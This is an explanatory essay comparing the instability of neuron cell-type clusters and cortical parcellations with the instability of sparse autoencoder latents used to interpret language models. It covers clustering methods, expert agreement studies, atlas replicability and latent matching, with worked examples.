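# Unstable cell types and brain maps in neuroscience, and their lessons for interpreting neural networks

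## How neurons, cortical areas and network features are classified

For more than a century, neuroscientists have sorted neurons into cell types, groups of cells that share lasting properties such as the genes they express, their shape, their connections or their electrical behaviour. They have also divided the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, into areas that differ from their surroundings in structure, connections or function. Both classifications still vary with the method used. In the last few years, researchers studying artificial neural networks have met a similar problem. They try to break a network's internal activity into features, properties that the network represents, but the list of features changes when they retrain their tool or change its size. Whether lessons from neuroscience apply to neural networks depends on how similar the procedures are.

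### Neurons and the cortex

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, mostly through branching extensions, and sends electrical pulses along a thin fibre. Papers usually give the human brain 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced that figure to a study of four brains. A second study, of five brains, found a clearly lower average, and the two studies together support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives a figure of roughly 16 billion neurons for the cortex, but the three sets of counts compared in the review range from 7.2 to 32 billion.

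Neuroscientists group neurons into types because there are too many to study one by one. If the cells in a group are similar enough, a result about a few of them should hold for the rest, and two laboratories can check that they are studying the same kind of cell. In a review, the neuroscientist Hongkui Zeng describes a type as cells with similar structure and function that differ from the cells in other types. This description doesn't specify which similarities count. Neuroscientists compare cells by their molecules, shape, wiring and electrical behaviour, and Zeng acknowledges that it is often unclear whether the types found with one kind of measurement (a modality) match those found with another.

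Gene expression is now the most widely used kind of data for building lists of cell types, partly because one project can measure thousands of genes in each of hundreds of thousands of cells, or even millions. Recording neurons' electrical behaviour on that scale is far harder, and that behaviour also changes with conditions.

### From a cell to a cell type

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes but use different ones. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into molecules of messenger RNA (mRNA). Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies, and *Current best practices in single‐cell RNA‐seq analysis* (Luecken and Theis, 2019) describes the procedure. The laboratory digests tissue to separate the cells, then isolates each cell in a well or droplet. Chemicals there break the cell open, capture its mRNA and convert it to DNA. Every molecule from the same well or droplet receives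 the same barcode, a short sequence that identifies its source. Many protocols also give each molecule its own tag. The laboratory then copies the DNA many times so that a machine can read it, and the tags prevent these extra copies from inflating the count. Software then sorts the readings by barcode and matches them to genes.

The result is a table with one row per barcode and one column per gene, often more than 20,000 columns, where each entry counts the mRNA copies detected from that gene. Not every row represents a single intact cell, because some droplets catch two cells, many catch none, and some cells have burst and leaked most of their mRNA. Analysts remove suspicious rows by setting thresholds, for instance on the total count. Luecken and Theis point out that nobody can say in advance what quality is good enough, so analysts judge it by whether the later steps make sense, and may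 go back and change the thresholds.

Two identical cells can yield different total counts for technical reasons, so the analyst rescales each cell's counts before comparing cells. The analyst then keeps the 1,000 to 5,000 genes that vary most between cells and compresses them into fewer dimensions. Similarity is usually measured by the straight-line distance between two cells in this compressed space. Correlation is a common alternative, and it can rank the same pairs of cells differently.

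With distances in hand, the analyst can run a clustering algorithm. An old one, k-means, divides the cells around *k* centres and needs *k* as an input. The standard approach today links each cell to its nearest neighbours, typically somewhere between 5 and 100 of them, and looks for densely linked communities in the resulting graph. "Densely" has an exact meaning. The algorithm searches for the assignment of cells to clusters that makes this quantity, the modularity, as large as possible:

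$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left[A_{ij} - \gamma\,\frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i, c_j)$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is 1 if cells $i$ and $j$ share a link and 0 if they do not, $k_i$ is the number of links cell $i$ has, $m$ is the number of links in the graph, and $\delta$ is 1 if the two cells have the same cluster label and 0 otherwise. The fraction $k_i k_j/2m$ is the number of links expected between the two cells by chance. For two cells with 10 links each in a graph of 1,000 links, it is 100/2,000, or 0.05. With $\gamma = 1$, putting these two cells in one cluster adds 0.95 to the sum if they share a link and subtracts 0.05 if they do not.

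The user picks $\gamma$, the resolution setting. At $\gamma = 4$ the same unlinked pair carries a penalty of 0.20 instead of 0.05. Large, loose clusters are therefore penalized more heavily, and the best assignment tends to have more and smaller clusters. The formula doesn't determine which $\gamma$ is right, so Luecken and Theis tell users to decide beforehand how much detail they want. The label "T cell", for a kind of immune cell, is good enough for some purposes even though it lumps together two kinds that other purposes require to be separate.

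No computer can try every possible assignment of thousands of cells to clusters, so the algorithms improve a provisional one step by step. The Louvain algorithm was the standard for years, but *Visualizing scRNA-Seq data at population scale with GloScope* reports that its refinement, the Leiden algorithm, has become the default in popular software. Leiden visits the cells in random order, and *scICER* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a different order can change the partition and even make a cluster appear or disappear.

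The analyst then names the clusters by finding marker genes, which are much more active in one cluster than in all the other cells, and comparing them with published lists for known types. This step matters more than it may seem to because, as Luecken and Theis write, "any clustering algorithm will produce a partition of the data". But marker genes alone cannot show that the partition is a good one. When Luecken and Theis clustered simulated random data, they still found genes that passed the usual statistical test, because the clusters came from the same counts that the test used.

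Repeating the procedure at several levels of detail gives a taxonomy, a tree of groups within groups. In the mouse brain taxonomies that Zeng reviews, the first split separates neurons from other cells, the next follows the large regions of the brain, and finer splits divide the neurons within a region. The smallest groups are transcriptomic clusters, which are sets of cells that an algorithm has grouped because they express similar genes. Zeng considers it an open question to what extent these clusters are true cell types. A cluster can also be one type of cell in a particular state, so it is best thought of as a candidate cell type.

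### From a brain scan to a map of the cortex

In 1909 the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann published a map of the cortex, with borders drawn where he saw the arrangement of cells change under the microscope. That method needs dead tissue, but most recent maps come from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of living people. Researchers turn the imaging data into a map in much the same way as they sort cells into types.

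Yeo, Krienen and colleagues (2011) give a good worked example in *The organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated by intrinsic functional connectivity*. They scanned 1,000 healthy adults aged 18 to 35, who lay with their eyes open and no task to do. The scanner measured blood flow and oxygen, which follow neural activity indirectly, at a spatial resolution of a few millimetres. The signal at each point of the cortex rises and falls over the minutes of a scan, and neuroscientists say that two points have high functional connectivity when their signals rise and fall together. This is only a correlation in time, and it can reflect a direct nerve connection, an indirect one, or what the person has recently been doing.

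Yeo and colleagues aligned the 1,000 cortical surfaces and computed a connectivity profile for each point, which lists how strongly its signal correlated with signals elsewhere. They then grouped points with similar profiles into clusters. Here too, the researchers had to choose a resolution, and they reported divisions into 7 and 17 networks. Researchers in this field usually name networks by looking at which tasks activate the same regions.

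A single network in this map can consist of several patches far apart, say one near the front of the brain and one near the back, because the clustering compared profiles and ignored distance. Another way to draw a map is to move along the surface and put a border wherever the profile changes abruptly. *Local-Global Parcellation of the Human Cerebral Cortex from Intrinsic Functional Connectivity MRI* (2018) states that almost all earlier maps of this kind used one approach or the other. The two approaches rest on different ideas of what a unit of cortex is. Someone who looks for borders expects an area to have an edge, whereas clustering by similarity groups points whether or not an edge separates the groups. Both methods produce a parcellation, a division of the cortex into parts that do not overlap.

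### From an activation to a set of latents

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, each layer takes in a list of numbers for every word or piece of a word in the text and adds its result to that list. The list at a given layer is called an activation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests picturing it as a vector of about 10,000 numbers.

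The activation of a single artificial neuron often does not stand for just one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations and represents many more features than the space has dimensions.

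A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but when $d$ is in the thousands it has room for an enormous number that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are present at any moment, the small overlaps between their directions do little harm. Each neuron then takes part in many features, which makes neurons hard to interpret one at a time. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

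A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering the directions. It is a small separate network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from the network they want to understand. The idea behind it came partly from neuroscience, where researchers in the 1990s broke natural images into sparse components and compared these with the responses of cells in the visual cortex. For an activation $h$ with $d$ numbers, an encoder computes a code $z$ with $n$ numbers, where $n$ is larger than $d$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from the code (some versions add further constants):

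$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Training adjusts the weights $W_{\text{enc}}$, $b$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ to make the following loss small, on average, over the collection:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between $h$ and $\hat h$. The right-hand term, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the entries of $z$ times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. The penalty is smaller for a code with a few active entries than for one that spreads the same activation over many. Each of the $n$ learned units is called a latent and has its own entry in $z$ and column in $W_{\text{dec}}$. The columns together form the dictionary. They usually have a fixed length of 1.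 Otherwise training could make every entry of $z$ tiny and every column long, which would reduce the penalty without making the code sparser.

A toy example with two dimensions and three latents shows what the loss does. The dictionary's columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The encoder has no constant $b$, and its three rows of weights are (1, −0.75), (−2, 1) and (0, 1.25). It computes 0, −2 and 5, which ReLU turns into the code (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The code (3, 4, 0) also reconstructs the activation perfectly, using the other two latents, but its loss is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7.

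Training therefore favours the single latent, which may reflect a single property of the network that lies along (0.6, 0.8). But the single latent would still have the lower loss if the network had two separate properties, along (1, 0) and (0, 1), that happened to occur together here in a proportion of three to four. The penalty also shrinks the entries of the code. The code (0, 0, 4.95) has a loss of 0.4975, slightly lower than that of (0, 0, 5), because the penalty is lower for smaller entries as well as for fewer of them. Several newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest entries of the code. A JumpReLU SAE sets an entry to zero when it falls below its latent's learned threshold, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

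Real dictionaries are much larger. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) studied Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, using publicly released SAEs with about 16,000 latents at each of 26 layers, or 425,984 in total. It used versions in which about 100 latents per layer were active at a time. Researchers name a latent by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what they have in common, sometimes using another language model to do this. One much-discussed latent, from the model Claude 3 Sonnet, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

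Many papers call that latent a feature. *Position* (2025), which recommends SAEs for finding things nobody was looking for, defines a feature in an SAE as the activation of a single latent. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) instead defines a latent as something the SAE has learned "rather than a feature of the data". The second usage is safer because a latent is part of the tool, and it takes evidence to show that it matches a feature of the network under study. The title *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) makes sense only if some latents might not be features. The latents it refers to are active on more than a tenth of all words or word pieces, sometimes more than half, and before that paper nobody had settled whether they reflected anything in the network or were a by-product of training.

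An SAE also differs formally from the two procedures from neuroscience. Clustering gives each cell one label and parcellation gives each point of the cortex one area, but an SAE gives each activation several latents at once, each with a strength. In the toy case, the encoder turns the activation (4, 4) into the code (1, 0, 5), meaning latent 1 at strength 1 plus latent 3 at strength 5, and the decoder rebuilds (4, 4) exactly. Some clustering methods let a cell belong partly to several groups, but those shares express how far the cell belongs to each alternative, whereas an SAE's latents are all present together, as parts of the activation. Because the dictionary is overcomplete, with more directions than dimensions, more than one combination of latents can rebuild the same activation exactly, as (3, 4) showed. These differences limit how far lessons about cell types carry over to latents.

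### The choices behind every classification

In all three cases somebody had to make decisions before any units could appear.

| Choice | Cell types | Cortical areas | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | k-means, Louvain, Leiden | Grouping by similarity, or detecting borders | Sparsity penalty, top-k, JumpReLU |
| Resolution | The setting γ, or the number of clusters | The number of networks or patches | The size of the dictionary |
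| Modality | Gene expression, shape, connections, electrical behaviour | Cell arrangement, functional connectivity, responses to tasks | Nearest counterpart: the place in the network from which the activations come |
| Sample | Which animals, tissue and cells | Which people, and what they did in the scanner | Which texts the network was reading |
| Seed | The random order in which the algorithm visits cells | The random starting point of the clustering | The random starting weights of the SAE |

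Yu and colleagues found that how the counts are prepared and how the graph is built also affect which clusterings are stable. Running several algorithms and combining their results does not avoid the problem of choosing, since, as *Clustering Deviation Index (CDI)* points out, different ways of combining them often disagree as well.

A change in the result means something different for each of these choices. The seed is an arbitrary number, so if a group of cells appears under one seed and not under another, the difference cannot be a fact about the brain. *Benchmarking computational methods for single-cell chromatin data analysis* describes cases in which a new seed changed even the number of clusters. When the resolution changes, a map with 7 networks and a map with 17 may both be right, as maps of countries and provinces can be, or the finer one may have drawn borders where none exist.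 A new modality may reveal something real that the old one could not detect, and a new sample may contain cells or people that really do differ. A new algorithm comes with an assumption about what a unit is, and that assumption can be wrong.

When a cell type, a cortical area or a latent disappears because researchers used another seed or asked for twice as many units, they may therefore have learned something about the brain or the network, or only something about their own method. They cannot tell which from a single classification.

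## Whether experts see the same units and give them the same names

One way to check a classification is to give the same material to a second expert. If the two experts disagree, they may have drawn different boundaries, so that one sees a single area where the other sees two, or they may have identified the same area but named it differently. A shared vocabulary would fix only the naming problem. It could even hide disagreements about boundaries, because two experts who both write "area 9" may mean different patches of cortex.

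### Borders under the microscope

Brodmann's 1909 map divides the human cortex into roughly 40 areas. Brodmann's chapter *Regional variations in cell structure of the cerebral cortex* lists what varies across the cortex: the number and structure of its layers, the size and density of its cells, and its thickness. Some changes are abrupt and others are gradual. *The fuzzy brain* points out that Brodmann knew this and drew lines anyway, arguing that the map would still show correctly where the regions lie relative to each other.

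Oskar and Cécile Vogt divided the cortex much more finely. *A new 3D myeloarchitectonic map of the human neocortex* (Nieuwenhuys and Broere, 2023) describes a research programme that ran from 1900 to 1970 and aimed to divide the mammalian cortex into basic units of structure and perhaps of function. The Vogts' numbered areas run from 1 to 66 in the frontal lobe alone. Brodmann and the Vogts both held that each area is an organ in its own right, which gave them a reason to keep looking for borders inside any large stretch of cortex that seemed uniform.

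Two published maps can differ because the brains differ, so comparing them doesn't show how reliable the mapmakers are. Lashley and Clark (1946) avoided this problem in *The cytoarchitecture of the cerebral cortex of ateles*. Sereno (1996) recounts in *Notes on Cortical Areas in Mammals* that they worked independently from a single set of spider monkey brain sections and divided the cortex very differently. They concluded that all mammals, including humans, have only about 10 cortical areas. They wrote that unless mapmakers stated criteria others could verify, such maps were "little more than the whim of the individual student".

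That sentence heads the chapter on mapping in *The Isocortex of Man*. In that book, the anatomists Bailey and von Bonin (1951) set out to keep only the distinctions that anybody can see. They studied the brain of a young man who had died in an accident, which pathologists had preserved within an hour of death. They pasted photographs of sections from many parts of the cortex onto cards, shuffled them and tried to sort them by region. They couldn't do it for large parts of the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes. They granted that any two photographs look different side by side, even when taken 200 micrometres apart in the same small region. They therefore took a difference seriously only if they could learn to recognize it without knowing where the section came from.

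This was a blind test, and much earlier work did poorly on it. Constantin von Economo, who had published a famous atlas in the 1920s, described one parietal area as more clearly layered than its neighbour, then described it as less so two pages later. Von Bonin had himself reported an "area 4s" in 1949, marked by a band of large cells, but could no longer find it. Area 9 was the most worrying case, because surgeons were reporting the effects of removing it. Two anatomists had failed to find it, and a third had drawn it with a very different shape. Bailey and von Bonin suspected that "area 9" had become merely a name for a location. They used blended colours instead of sharp lines in their own map.

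### Where the sceptics overcorrected

Primary visual cortex, the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex, contains a white line that anatomists had noticed by 1782, and its border is about as clear as any in the brain. Bailey and von Bonin designed their summary diagram to show that borders are vague, and Sereno complains that they blurred even this one, calling it an example of theory shaping observation. The criticism fits the diagram better than the book's text, which shows that they did see the border. They call the area's extent easy to determine and say that anybody can see how it differs from the area next to it.

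The more serious error concerns a border Bailey and von Bonin had no means of seeing. They called Brodmann's area 19, which lies in front of the easily recognized visual areas, a vague zone. In monkeys, area 19 included a patch now called MT, the middle temporal area. Sereno lists the kinds of evidence that now define a visual area, including the cells and fibres seen under the microscope, the connections with other areas, the way neighbouring points of the visual field map onto neighbouring points of cortex, and the responses of single neurons, for instance to movement in one direction. MT is distinct by many of these criteria at once. Researchers have also found it in bush babies, whose ancestors separated from those of monkeys at least 40 million years ago.

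The shuffled-card test measured what trained observers could distinguish using one kind of stain. They failed, so nobody should draw a border on that evidence. Lashley and Clark also concluded that there were only about ten areas to find, which did not follow from the test. However, the evidence for MT does not support the 66 frontal areas, each of which would need converging evidence of its own. *Myeloarchitectonic maps of the human cerebral cortex* collects reasonable criticisms of the Vogts' maps, including that they relied on few brains, subjective borders, and tissue that had deteriorated after death.

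Anatomists eventually relied less on the eye. Some used photometry to measure the amount of fibre insulation in a section. Later, according to *Brain Structure and Function*, a retrospective on the journal of that name, Karl Zilles and colleagues developed a way to test the position of a border statistically. Such a test lets others reproduce or challenge a border, but it can still miss an area like MT if the stain doesn't show it.

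### The same cells, sorted by 42 experts

Experts classifying single neurons start from the same objects. They don't have to decide where each cell ends, so any disagreement is about the categories. In *New insights into the classification and nomenclature of cortical GABAergic interneurons*, DeFelipe, López-Cruz and colleagues (2013) measured how far specialists agreed when classifying interneurons. These cells have output fibres (axons) that stay within the cortex, and they mostly inhibit other cells. They make up perhaps 10 to 30% of cortical neurons and vary greatly in shape.

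The specialists looked at images of 320 interneurons from six species. Published accounts differ on how many people took part. *Classification of GABAergic interneurons by leading neuroscientists* (Mihaljević, Benavides-Piccione and colleagues, 2019) explains that 48 neuroscientists participated, but the 2013 analysis used only the 42 who classified every cell. For each cell, participants chose one of nine named types or "other" and answered five simpler questions, such as whether the axon stays within one layer of the cortex. A help page defined every option.

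Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others, so DeFelipe and colleagues also used an index called Fleiss' pi:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen experts gave the same answer for a randomly chosen cell, and $p_j$ is the share of all answers that fall in category $j$. $P_e$ is the agreement that guessing would produce if the guessers used each category as often as the experts did. Suppose 95% of all answers to a yes-or-no question are "yes". Guessers would then agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. If the experts agree 92.4% of the time, $\pi$ is only (0.924 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.2.

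In the study, the question with the highest raw agreement was whether the image showed enough of the cell to classify it. But nearly all the experts said yes for nearly every cell, so agreement corrected for chance was low. For the questions about the layout of the axon, raw agreement was above 0.7 and corrected agreement was medium to high. For the choice of cell type, raw agreement was below 0.5.

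The experts agreed well on chandelier cells, whose axons end in short vertical rows that look like candlesticks, and on Martinotti cells, whose axons climb and branch again higher up. They agreed moderately on two other types and poorly on the rest, including "common basket", "large basket" and "common type". The definitions probably explain much of the difference. Chandelier cells have a conspicuous distinguishing feature, while large basket cells differ from common basket cells mainly in how far their axons spread, and "common type" cells are those whose axons have no obvious target or direction.

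DeFelipe and colleagues then tried merging categories. Merging can't reduce raw agreement, because two experts who gave the same answer before still do afterwards. But it also makes agreement by chance more likely, so $\pi$ rises only if the experts had mixed up the merged categories more often, relative to chance, than categories in general. $\pi$ rose when the researchers merged common type, common basket and large basket, and fell when they merged Martinotti or chandelier cells with another type. The experts evidently shared a boundary around Martinotti cells, but not one between the two kinds of basket cell.

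Three experts described the shape of cell number 79 in much the same way but gave it different names. In their answers, which Mihaljević and colleagues print as an example, all three agreed that its axon crossed layers, stayed within one column of cortex and lay to one side of the cell's input branches. One called it a Martinotti cell, another called it a horse-tail cell, and the third rejected all the options and wrote "columnar basket".

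The experts disagreed partly about the boundaries between cell types and partly about their names. DeFelipe and colleagues built a statistical model of each expert's choices and used it to estimate what a cell was likely to look like if that expert called it a Martinotti cell or a common basket cell. The estimates were similar across experts for Martinotti cells but differed for common basket cells, so the experts meant different things by the second name. "Double bouquet cell" is an older example of a name with more than one meaning. Some researchers use it for cells with two opposite tufts of input branches, whatever the shape of the axon, and others use it for cells whose axons hang down in a bundle like a horse's tail. There were also too many names. The experts who chose "other" supplied 251 distinct names of their own, and most of the entries had no definition.

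Some experts disagreed with themselves. The images included 79 cells scanned from earlier publications, and DeFelipe and colleagues found that the experts who had published those cells frequently gave them a different name the second time, though they had probably known more about each cell than its shape when they first named it. Mihaljević and colleagues later found more consistency, with four experts matching their own earlier labels for 91 of 104 cells, or 87.5%. But these were different cells and the task was easier, because they kept only cells that had originally carried one of four broad labels and counted three of the study's types as "basket". People can name broad types consistently even when they are inconsistent about finer ones.

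To ask experts whether an axon stays within a column, DeFelipe and colleagues had to define a column's width, and they arbitrarily chose 300 micrometres. The experts agreed fairly well, but they could have agreed just as well if the width had been 250 micrometres, because a clear rule produces agreement whether or not the cortex has an edge at that distance.

### Naming a picture of a network

Brain-imaging researchers have run a similar test on the large networks that appear in scans. *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature* (Uddin, Betzel and colleagues, 2023) reports an online survey that showed people 93 images of networks and 7 lures, with the request "Please name this network." Of the 956 people who enrolled, 611 answered at least some questions and 77 answered all of them. Two coders then merged trivial variants of the same name.

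| Most common answer for one image | Share giving it | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Somato network | 97% | 99 |
| Default network | 93% | 99 |
| Visual network | 92% | 101 |
| Salience network | 22% | 49 |
| Default mode network | 21% | 63 |
| Other | 17% | 66 |

The upper three rows are the best images for each of the three networks that people recognized reliably, and the lower three come from the bottom of the ranking. The percentages for the bottom images probably overstate agreement, because they leave out people who didn't name the image. An average of 93 people named each of the 25 images with the most agreement, compared with 63 for the 25 with the least, and Uddin and colleagues suspect that people skipped images they were unsure about.

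The default network, a set of regions that are less active during many tasks than at rest, appears near both ends of the table. Almost everyone recognizes a typical image of this network, but respondents can disagree sharply about another image with the same most popular label. Agreement therefore depends on the image as well as the name. The survey's images also came with outlines already drawn, so a respondent could write "default network" while believing that the network's true extent was larger or smaller.

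Researchers disagree about that extent. Uddin and colleagues note that published reports often don't define the network precisely, though researchers all seem to recognize it on sight. One method splits it into a front and a back part, while another separates a part linked to the medial temporal lobe from a part linked to the upper medial prefrontal cortex. The survey led to rules for reporting networks, which should help with names but can't show which of these splits is right.

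### Labels on latents

Researchers who label SAE latents are mostly in the same position as the survey's respondents, because they usually see only the texts on which a latent is most active. Suppose that a latent is active on 10,000 passages, and that the 20 strongest all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Ten people who read only those 20 would very likely all label the latent "Golden Gate Bridge", and so would a language model. But if 6,000 of the other 9,980 passages are about other bridges, or about nothing in particular, the label they agree on describes less than half of what the latent responds to.

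Automated methods can examine more of that range. A common approach gives the label to a second language model, which predicts which passages activate the latent. Suppose the latent is active on 10,000 passages in the collection, including 4,000 of the 5,000 that mention the bridge. The label is then right for 80% of the passages it picks out but covers only 40% of those on which the latent is active. A test that takes its active examples only from the top of the range would not reveal the 40% figure. A label can also separate active from inactive passages correctly but fail to predict how strongly the latent responds.

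A label that passed all these checks would show only that the latent responds to something people can describe. The 300-micrometre column was also easy to describe. The label would not show whether the network uses the described property as a unit, or whether another latent, or a combination of several, would capture the property better.

Adding more labellers helps only under certain conditions. Mihaljević and colleagues defend majority votes among neuroscientists, arguing that many diverse judges, each better than chance, tend to be accurate when their answers are combined. That seems fair for 48 people from different laboratories, at least for cells that have a correct answer. Two language models trained on much the same text are less diverse, and asking one model ten times adds almost no diversity. Lures would help here, as they did in the survey, because language models have given plausible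 explanations even for latents from networks with random weights. Unlike survey respondents, who can skip a puzzling picture, a model told to explain a latent will usually produce some explanation.

Labels are riskiest when researchers use them to compare two dictionaries. Two SAEs may each contain a latent called "Golden Gate Bridge", but the two latents may point in quite different directions and be active on largely different passages. Or the SAEs may contain almost the same latent, which one labeller calls "suspension bridges" and another "San Francisco landmarks" because they happened to see different top examples. Matching the latents by name would give the wrong answer in both cases. It is safer to compare their directions, or the passages on which each is active, before considering the names.

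## Whether an independent run finds the same units

Experts may agree on a unit only because they all learned from the same books, so another check is replicability, the degree to which an independent dataset or run yields the same units. The two fields differ in how independent the second run is. A second atlas of cell types comes from other animals, another laboratory and often another way of preparing the tissue, so a cluster may not reappear because the samples differed. Researchers who retrain an SAE usually keep the same network and the same texts, in the same order, and change only the random seed, so differences in the network or texts cannot explain a missing latent. A replication rate of 40% would therefore be a worse result for an SAE than for a cell atlas.

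### Two atlases of the mouse brain

*Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* (French, Suresh and Gillis, 2025) compares two atlases that each cover the entire mouse brain. One team sequenced more than 4 million cells and sorted them into 5,322 clusters. The other sequenced 4.4 million cell nuclei, which contain only part of a cell's mRNA, and sorted them into 5,030 clusters. The similar totals are weak evidence that the clusters match, because the number of clusters depends on the settings. French and colleagues asked whether each cluster in one atlas holds the same kind of cell as a cluster in the other.

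Marker genes would be the simplest way to find out, since both teams had published a short list of them, typically four, for each cluster. French and colleagues first tested these lists within the atlas they came from. They ranked all the cells by how active the listed genes were and checked whether those of the right cluster came out on top. They measured this with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen cell of the right cluster ranks above a randomly chosen other cell. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three cells of the right cluster score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four other cells score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The cell from the right cluster scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

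The marker lists distinguished their clusters well from all other cells, with average scores of 0.945 and 0.926 in the two atlases, but not from closely related clusters. When French and colleagues compared each cluster only with the other cluster that best fitted its markers, the average dropped below 0.3, so cells from the other cluster usually ranked higher. Only 304 of the 5,322 lists in the single-cell atlas fitted their own cluster better than any other.

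Neighbour voting uses many more genes. *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data* (Crow, Paul and colleagues, 2018) introduced it in a program called MetaNeighbor. The program correlates the gene expression of every cell with that of every other cell, across datasets. It then hides the cluster labels in one dataset and scores each cell there for cluster X by its similarity to the labelled cells of X in the other dataset, which serve as the voting neighbours. If the cells of cluster Y in the unlabelled dataset score higher for X than the other cells there do, the AUROC for that pair of clusters is high. Because the cells are ranked within a single dataset, a moderate overall difference between nuclei and whole cells does little harm. Crow and colleagues also found that the score hardly changes when a cell type makes up 1% of the cells instead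 of 20%, which matters because the brain has many rare types.

French and colleagues ran this program on 8.3 million cells and nuclei with 3,534 genes. Nearly every cluster had a counterpart in the other atlas with an AUROC above 0.95. Scores this high are easy to get when the comparison covers the whole brain, so they don't show that replication was almost perfect. Suppose one cluster's cells outrank all others except those of a sister cluster, from which they are indistinguishable. If the sister cluster holds one in 5,000 of the other cells, the AUROC is 1 − 0.5/5,000, or 0.9999.

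To remove this advantage, French and colleagues computed a "best-versus-next" score. For each cluster, they took only the two most similar clusters in the other atlas and measured how often a cell from the best match was more similar to the original cluster than a cell from the runner-up. The average was about 0.6, not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

| | Single-cell atlas | Single-nucleus atlas |
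|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 5,322 | 5,030 |
| Average best-versus-next score | 0.598 | 0.627 |
| Clusters in reciprocal pairs | 2,009 (38%) | 2,009 (40%) |
| Share of cells or nuclei in those clusters | 50.2% | 76.2% |
| Share of cells or nuclei in the ten largest clusters | 28.9% | 52.4% |

Two clusters form a reciprocal pair if each is the other's best match. French and colleagues found 2,009 such pairs, covering about two in five clusters. The pairs cover larger shares of the cells, but those shares depend heavily on a few huge clusters. Even among reciprocal pairs, the best-versus-next score averaged only a little over 0.65, and 612 pairs met a stricter set of thresholds.

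The count of 2,009 is also weaker evidence than it seems. French and colleagues used symmetric scores (the score of X for Y equals that of Y for X), so a reciprocal pair is any entry in the score table that is the largest in both its row and its column. A table of random numbers with 5,322 rows and 5,030 columns would contain, on average, (5,322 × 5,030)/(5,322 + 5,030 − 1), or about 2,600, such entries. The real scores are far from random, since they separate the broad kinds of cell very well. But among close relatives, whose scores barely differ, chance could have produced many of the pairs.

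Location is better evidence because neither the clustering nor the matching used it. In 80.8% of the reciprocal pairs, both clusters had their largest share of cells in the same brain region, out of 19 regions. Related cells often sit in the same region, so even a random choice among related clusters would do fairly well on that test. Distance is stronger evidence. The centres of paired clusters were 0.43 millimetres apart on average, while the next-best matches were 0.95 millimetres away. If the choice between best and next-best had been random, the two distances would have been about equal. The pairs therefore carry information about fine types, though not enough to sort individual cells reliably.

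Replicability also varied across brain regions, which a single rate for the whole brain would hide. When French and colleagues compared the atlases with smaller mouse datasets, 71% of the cells from the cerebellum fell in replicable clusters, but only 21% of those from the hypothalamus, which contains far more kinds of cell. They suggest that the cerebellum did well partly because its most common neurons express few genes, which keeps an algorithm from splitting them into small clusters. The hypothalamus may have as many types as the atlases show, but two teams may still divide its cells differently.

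### Matching the latents of two SAEs

The latents of an SAE have no fixed order. Shuffling them, with each encoder row moved along with its decoder column, doesn't change what the SAE computes. So to compare two SAEs, researchers must first work out which latents correspond. They usually do this by cosine similarity, which for two directions of length 1 is the sum of the products of their entries. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most studies count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of at most about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost never that close, even though 46 degrees may seem like a wide angle.

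The simplest rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, but two latents can then share a partner. Suppose one SAE has latents at 0 and 50 degrees in a plane and the other has latents at 30 and 85 degrees. The latent at 30 degrees is the nearest neighbour of both latents in the first SAE. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. It pairs 0 with 30 and 50 with 85, for an average cosine of 0.84, because the alternative (50 with 30 and 0 with 85) averages 0.51.

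Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder columns. They called a latent shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, had explained in an earlier blog post that this threshold excludes more than 99% of the latents for which the two matchings disagree. Matching dictionaries of 131,000 latents took eight hours and over 300 gigabytes of memory.

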